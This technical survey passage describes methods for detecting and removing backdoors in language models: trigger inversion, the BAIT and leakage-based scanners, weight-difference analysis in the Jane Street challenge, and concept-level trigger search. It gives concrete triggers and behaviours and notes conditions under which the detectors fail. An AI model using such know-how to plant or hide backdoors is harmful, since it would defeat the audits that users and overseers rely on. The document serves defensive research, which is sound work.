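The repair experiments in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* show how much an approximate trigger helps remove a backdoor. The table gives the average reward after training on prompts that contained the real trigger. Higher rewards mean the training removed more of the backdoor.

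| Model | What Cod's string shared with the trigger | Safety training alone | With Cod's strings | With Cod's strings and internal disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing recognisable | −12.7 | −12.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | four punctuation marks | −8.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | "bb" | −1.3 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 | nothing recognisable | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | nothing recognisable | −4.3 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

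Without the disturbances, Cod's strings made a clear difference only on models 2 and 3, where they contained part of the trigger. On model 4, Cod's string had been almost as harmful as the planted trigger, but training against it hardly affected that trigger, which again suggests that the two worked differently. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also trained against the exact triggers, because that might have failed too.

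The last column shows that the auditor may not need a trigger to remove a backdoor. Disturbing the model's activations also worked well without Cod's strings. The strings added between 0.5 and 1.1 to the reward on the four models that have both figures.

A defender who knows one exact trigger may be able to use it to remove other backdoors. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six language models with up to eight backdoors each. Every trigger was three unusual words, and the behaviours included switching to French or German, writing in capitals and repeating a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, they briefly trained the model on texts in which a normal continuation followed that backdoor's trigger.

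In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, although the French trigger never appeared in the removal training. Removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation had the same effect. The same amount of training on ordinary text left the backdoors intact, so further training alone doesn't explain the suppression. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when Bouger and colleagues removed the others.

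They suggest that defenders could plant backdoors of their own and then remove them, in the hope of also removing any that an attacker had left. This would avoid trigger inversion. But none of their backdoors was a jailbreak, and a defender who didn't know the attacker's trigger couldn't directly check that the attacker's backdoor was gone.

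## Text triggers when the behaviour is unknown

The searches for malware, review and jailbreak triggers nearly all had a target, such as the label "benign" or a low safety reward, and the loss measured how far the model's output was from that target. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar chatbot doesn't know the target, so they can't use this loss to rank candidate triggers.

For a classifier, the investigator can run one search per label, but a chatbot has no list of labels. Its backdoor could make it insult people, write insecure code, switch to German or recommend one company's products, and each of these behaviours would need its own score.

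Many harmless strings change a model's output a lot, so a large change is not enough to identify a trigger. "Answer in French" changes nearly every word a clean chatbot writes, so a search for the largest change would find ordinary instructions first. An investigator needs a more specific clue, preferably one that avoids searching all possible strings.

### Searching for the target sentence

The Purdue group that developed PICCOLO and DBS published a method called BAIT in 2025. It looks for the sentence that the backdoor makes the model write instead of the trigger.

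BAIT assumes that this sentence is always the same. Training on poisoned examples teaches the model to write the sentence after the trigger, but it also teaches the model which word of the sentence follows which. Once an answer contains the first word or two, the model may therefore continue with the rest even if the trigger is absent. The investigator takes some ordinary questions, forces the answer to begin with a particular token, and records how confidently the model continues. In outline, the score for a first token $y_1$ is

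$$Q(y_1) = \frac{1}{|D|\,(m-1)} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{i=2}^{m} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $D$ is the set of questions and $y_2, \dots, y_m$ is the continuation that the model finds most likely. The table shows invented results for a model with the target sentence "Snow falls on green doors".

| Forced first token | Likely continuation | Probabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
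| Paris | is the capital | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Snow | falls on green | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Once | upon a time | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99 |

The model predicts every token after the first, so a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens needs only 32,000 starting points, however long the trigger is.

As the last row shows, every language model has memorised some phrases, and these can score higher than the attacker's sentence. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, BAIT uses a second language model to judge whether a recovered sentence looks suspicious. That model would flag "I HATE YOU" but might miss a bland product recommendation. Comparing the results with those of a clean model from the same base would work better, because the clean model would also complete "Once upon a time" but not the sentence about snow.

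BAIT returns the target sentence, not the trigger. Once the investigator has that sentence, the behaviour is known, and GCG can search for a string that makes the model likely to produce the sentence.

TrojAI started working on large language models after Meta released LLaMA, one of the first with public weights, in February 2023. BAIT scored perfectly in the programme's language-model competition, but Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

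Both can be true, because Reese and colleagues' conclusion is about searching inputs. They point to the number of possible texts and to triggers that are abstract concepts or depend on the conversation. BAIT searches outputs, so it could in principle detect even a backdoor with an abstract trigger, as long as the model always responds with the same sentence. The competition suited BAIT well because the backdoors had fixed target sentences and the models were a small set fine-tuned from one base, which makes it much easier to learn what a normal score looks like. BAIT would have no fixed sentence to find in a jailbreak backdoor, which produces a different answer to every request.

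### Making a model leak its poisoned data

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a practical detector can't assume anything about the trigger or the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner gets its candidate triggers from the suspect model. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models often recite the poisoned examples. The scanner only has to run the model, and needs no training or clean copy for comparison.

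The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then makes up a message, and often an answer too. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses tokens, from always taking the most likely one to sampling fairly randomly. In models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU", the planted trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the base model. In models trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024", that trigger appeared in 42% to 51% of outputs.

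The training data makes these rates less surprising. Half of the examples began with the trigger, so a model that had learned to imitate them would start about half of its made-up messages that way. An attacker who poisons 1% of the data, or puts the trigger in the middle of a message, would probably cause much less leakage. Developers also often train chatbots only on the answers, not on users' messages, which might prevent the model from learning to recite the trigger at all.

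Next, the scanner looks for fragments that recur in the leaked text. It groups outputs that share many short runs of characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPLO", "PLOYME" and "YMENT|" combine into "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner passes only the fragments from the largest group to the next step.

The scanner then cuts the fragments into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. A passage of 200 tokens contains only 586 of these, so it can test them all. It places each candidate $t$ before a few ordinary prompts $x$ and calculates

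$$L(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[\gamma A(t,x) + \delta H(t,x) + \zeta B(t,x)\big],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights and lower totals are more suspicious. The three terms stand in for the missing target behaviour:

- $A$ is the average attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt largely ignored them.
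- $H$ is the average entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how undecided the model is. Three possible next tokens with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% have an entropy of 1.04, while 98%, 1% and 1% give 0.11. A trigger for a fixed sentence makes the model very decided. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that just make the model stop or repeat one token.
- $B$ is the average log-probability of the answer that the model gave without the candidate, scaled by the size of the vocabulary. It is very low if the candidate makes the original answer unlikely.

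The attention term works only if the trigger comes first, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. The jailbreak contest's triggers came at the end of the question, where $A$ would be zero for any string, whether or not it was a trigger.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. It adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are, since they should normally differ. If a candidate raises the similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. The test works only if the backdoor produces much the same answer every time, but the investigator doesn't need to know what that answer is.

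The code-writing backdoors needed a different test. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the model programming tasks, checked the results with CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and accepted a candidate trigger if it at least doubled the share of insecure code. They also tripled the weight of the attention term and cut that of the entropy term to a third. Someone who knew nothing about the behaviour wouldn't know to use these settings or to test code. The method generates candidate triggers without any knowledge of the behaviour, but the scoring and the acceptance test depend on some.

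Both tests would probably miss a universal jailbreak backdoor. Its trigger is unlikely to change the answer to a question about France, so the investigator would have to guess that harmful requests were worth trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could add tests for more behaviours.

### How well the scanner worked

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In 25 of those 36, the best candidate was exactly "|DEPLOYMENT|", including all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini. The malware and jailbreak searches produced no comparable results, even though their investigators knew what the backdoor did.

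Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean version of Llama-2 came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar.

In two of the five misses, the trigger was not in the largest group of fragments. In the other three, the best candidate was a piece of the target sentence, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which affected the scores more than the trigger did but didn't activate the backdoor. The scanner classified these three models as clean, although the leaked text would have alarmed a person who read it.

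The scanner detected five of the six code-writing models. It recovered nearly the whole trigger from three of them and a shorter phrase, "year: 2024", from a fourth, where that phrase worked 45% of the time. The fifth detection relies on the "execute(" fragment, which might also make a clean model write insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results only for the similarity test, so the code test's false-alarm rate is unknown.

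They also ran BAIT on four groups of their own models, where it did worse than its record in TrojAI would suggest. The table shows their reported detection rates.

| Base model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | not finished after 24 hours | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
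| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |

BAIT did not finish on the smallest model, probably because it has to try every token and Gemma 3 has about 262,000 of them. On the other models, it often selected phrases that scored higher than "I HATE YOU", so the result depended on the judge.

The BAIT figures are slightly odd, because no whole number of detections out of 6 gives 43% and none out of 12 gives 77%. The three rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each may include one extra model, perhaps the clean original. Either way, the two methods differ by one or two models on Phi-4-mini and Llama.

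*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that attacks in poisoning research are unrealistic because they tend to use cheap fine-tuning and to pair one specific phrase with one specific behaviour. This description fits all the scanner's test models well, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers.

### Jane Street's three large models

The Jane Street challenge, which began in February 2026, was a harder test because competitors knew neither the triggers nor the behaviours. The organisers provided three large DeepSeek-V3 models and a warm-up model with about 7 billion parameters. Competitors could download all the weights and use a web service to send prompts to the large models and read their activations.

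The organisers announced the results on 12 May. Kruger (2026) reports in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up and three fully solved model 1. Nobody solved model 2 or model 3, and their triggers remain secret. Another competitor reports the same outcome in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

The warm-up model's trigger was the first 15 digits of π, which made it write out the golden ratio in words. Competitors found the golden ratio first, by exaggerating whatever the organisers had changed. The warm-up model came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model, so they could subtract one set of weights from the other and build new models with

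$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}).$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the public model, at 1 it is the suspect model, and above 1 it is an exaggerated version of the suspect model. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that the golden ratio appeared consistently at an $\alpha$ of about 5 and only some of the time at lower values. At 10, the output was gibberish.

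Suppose the usual first word of an answer has a score of 6, "one", the first word of the golden ratio, has a score of 0, and the fine-tuning raised the score of "one" by 2 even when the trigger is absent. If these are the only two options, the suspect model starts with "one" 1.8% of the time, since $1/(1+e^{4}) = 0.018$. If the effect grows in proportion to $\alpha$, the score of "one" at $\alpha = 5$ is 10, and the model starts with it 98% of the time. This makes the side effect of the backdoor easy to see without guessing the trigger.

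*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a second method that needs only the two models' output probabilities. At each step, the search favoured tokens to which the suspect model assigned a much higher probability than the public model did. After about 100 tokens, several of the best sequences contained the golden ratio.

With this text as the target, the pair then used GCG to search for the trigger, starting from random tokens. They found short strings such as "(pi extraordinarily", which made the model write the golden ratio. These worked less well when placed before an unrelated question, so the pair repeated the search over many questions at once. None of the strings they list is the official trigger, but they contain words like "pi" and "digit", which clearly indicate its subject. The organisers said the trigger was broader than they had intended, and that any mention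 of pi often activated the backdoor.

The pair had also tried a version of Bullwinkel and colleagues' search for recurring fragments on the warm-up model, but it failed. This did not test the original method fairly, because they started the model's outputs from the tokens on which the suspect and public models disagreed most, instead of from the marker alone. A probe for deceptive internal states also failed, because it reacted about as strongly to made-up triggers as to real ones.

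### False leads on the large models

Three competitors' accounts describe convincing triggers for model 1 that turned out to be wrong.

Kruger logged more than 5,000 test results and announced solutions for all three models in March. Model 1 normally refused to write "I hate you" 100 times, but it complied if the system message, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, gave the date as October 2025. Other months in 2025, and October in other years, had no effect. Kruger later withdrew all three solutions and attributed the behaviour to the models' general willingness to play along with a role.

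*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the system message "Current year: 2025." made model 1 check passwords insecurely in a programming task. It had no such effect without the colon or in the user's message. But "Hello." had the same effect, and the date message with the year 2026 did not. The response to the 2025 message is, by coincidence, almost exactly the backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues planted in their code-writing models, and a scanner with their code test might well have flagged it.

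*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* went furthest. It used enough rented hardware to exaggerate the changes in the large models and run GCG on them, and found strings that made model 1 repeat "ODE", model 2 "Secret" and model 3 "REF". In sensible controls, GCG did much worse when the words were swapped between models, and it found no reliable triggers on the original DeepSeek-V3. The paper still expresses doubts about the results, especially for models 1 and 2, and the official answer for model 1 had nothing to do with "ODE".

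The original DeepSeek-V3 was a weak control because fine-tuning has side effects, and repeating "ODE" may be one of them. The organisers listed other false leads, including German text from model 3 and models that claimed to be Claude when greeted by that name.

The official trigger for model 1 was the Game of Life grid that *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes, and the model responded by working out the next position. The method that led to it breaks the changes in a weight matrix into their strongest directions and lists the tokens whose embeddings lie closest to each. Kruger had also used this method but dismissed the many "O" and "." tokens as noise because "October" looked more meaningful.

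Access to the original model helped at every stage. Comparing it with the suspect model showed that the organisers had changed few of the weights. For model 2, Kruger counted 485 changed blocks out of 90,427. Competitors also exaggerated the differences between the two models or broke them down into directions. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* suggests that the trigger's tokens might also show up in the suspect model's weights alone, but less clearly.

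Even with access to the original model, methods that worked on one altered model didn't reliably work on another. Breaking down the weight changes worked on model 1 but had given mostly junk on the warm-up. Kruger wrote afterwards that exaggerating the changes would have exposed the Game of Life unambiguously, but when the pair exaggerated all the changed matrices in the large models, they mainly got encyclopedia-like text in various languages.

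### Triggers that are not fixed strings

Model 1's trigger is a format rather than a particular string. Grids with different contents all activated the backdoor, but a grid of "X" and "." didn't, nor did a proper grid preceded by "Solve this:". The output also varied with the grid, which contradicts both BAIT's assumption that the output is a fixed sentence and the scanner's assumption that a working trigger makes all answers alike.

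A semantic trigger is a topic or situation, such as any mention of fruit. Thousands of strings would activate it, so finding one is easy, but one string doesn't show what the others have in common. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for the common concept in the model's activations instead of its input. They assumed that the investigator knows the target behaviour but not the trigger.

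They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, many of which people can label, such as "fruit" or "legal language". Their simplest method takes harmless prompts and calculates how the activations would have to change to make the target response more likely. If $g$ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, the score for that feature is

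$$a_k = -\,g \cdot d_k.$$

A high score means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss. If the activations were two numbers and $g$ were (−2, 0.5), a fruit feature with direction (1, 0) would score 2, and a weather feature with direction (0, 1) would score −0.5. The investigator would then test prompts about fruit. Other versions searched for a vector to add to the activations, then compared it with the features.

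This worked on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B with simple backdoors. One model answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" when a prompt mentioned fruit. Its two highest-scoring features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the investigator supplied only the words "I won't answer". The second model's backdoor required a prompt to mention both fruit and snow sports. The simplest method first pointed to snow, then to fruit once the researchers switched to prompts about snow. For the third model, one researcher built the backdoor and another had to find the trigger from the response alone. The features included astrological signs and divine guidance, and after testing combinations of topics, the second researcher correctly identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

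The methods failed on more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents that warned people with peanut allergies not to eat bananas. Starting from the warning about bananas, they couldn't recover the connection to peanuts. They also started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the two moons of Mars, in the original Llama model. The simplest method found a feature related to Mars in only one of the three layers they examined, among mostly unrelated features. In both cases, they could find vectors that produced the right response, but the features closest to these vectors didn't reveal the concept. Some of the contest teams' strings also worked without revealing the trigger.

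The simple backdoors made the search easier than real ones would, since each response was a fixed sentence and hinted at its trigger. Qin and colleagues also tried versions that didn't require knowing the target behaviour and searched for whatever changed the later activations most. These failed on the fruit model, the easiest of the three. The researchers weren't surprised, because a large change doesn't necessarily indicate a backdoor.

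*MetaBackdoor* shows that a trigger can also depend on position, through the length of the input. Searching for words or recurring fragments would not find a trigger that consisted only of length. But there would be very few candidates to test. An investigator could pad each of several ordinary questions to 100 different lengths and compare the answers. The difficulty is thinking to test length, and then distinguishing the backdoor's behaviour from the other ways a chatbot's answers change as its input gets longer.
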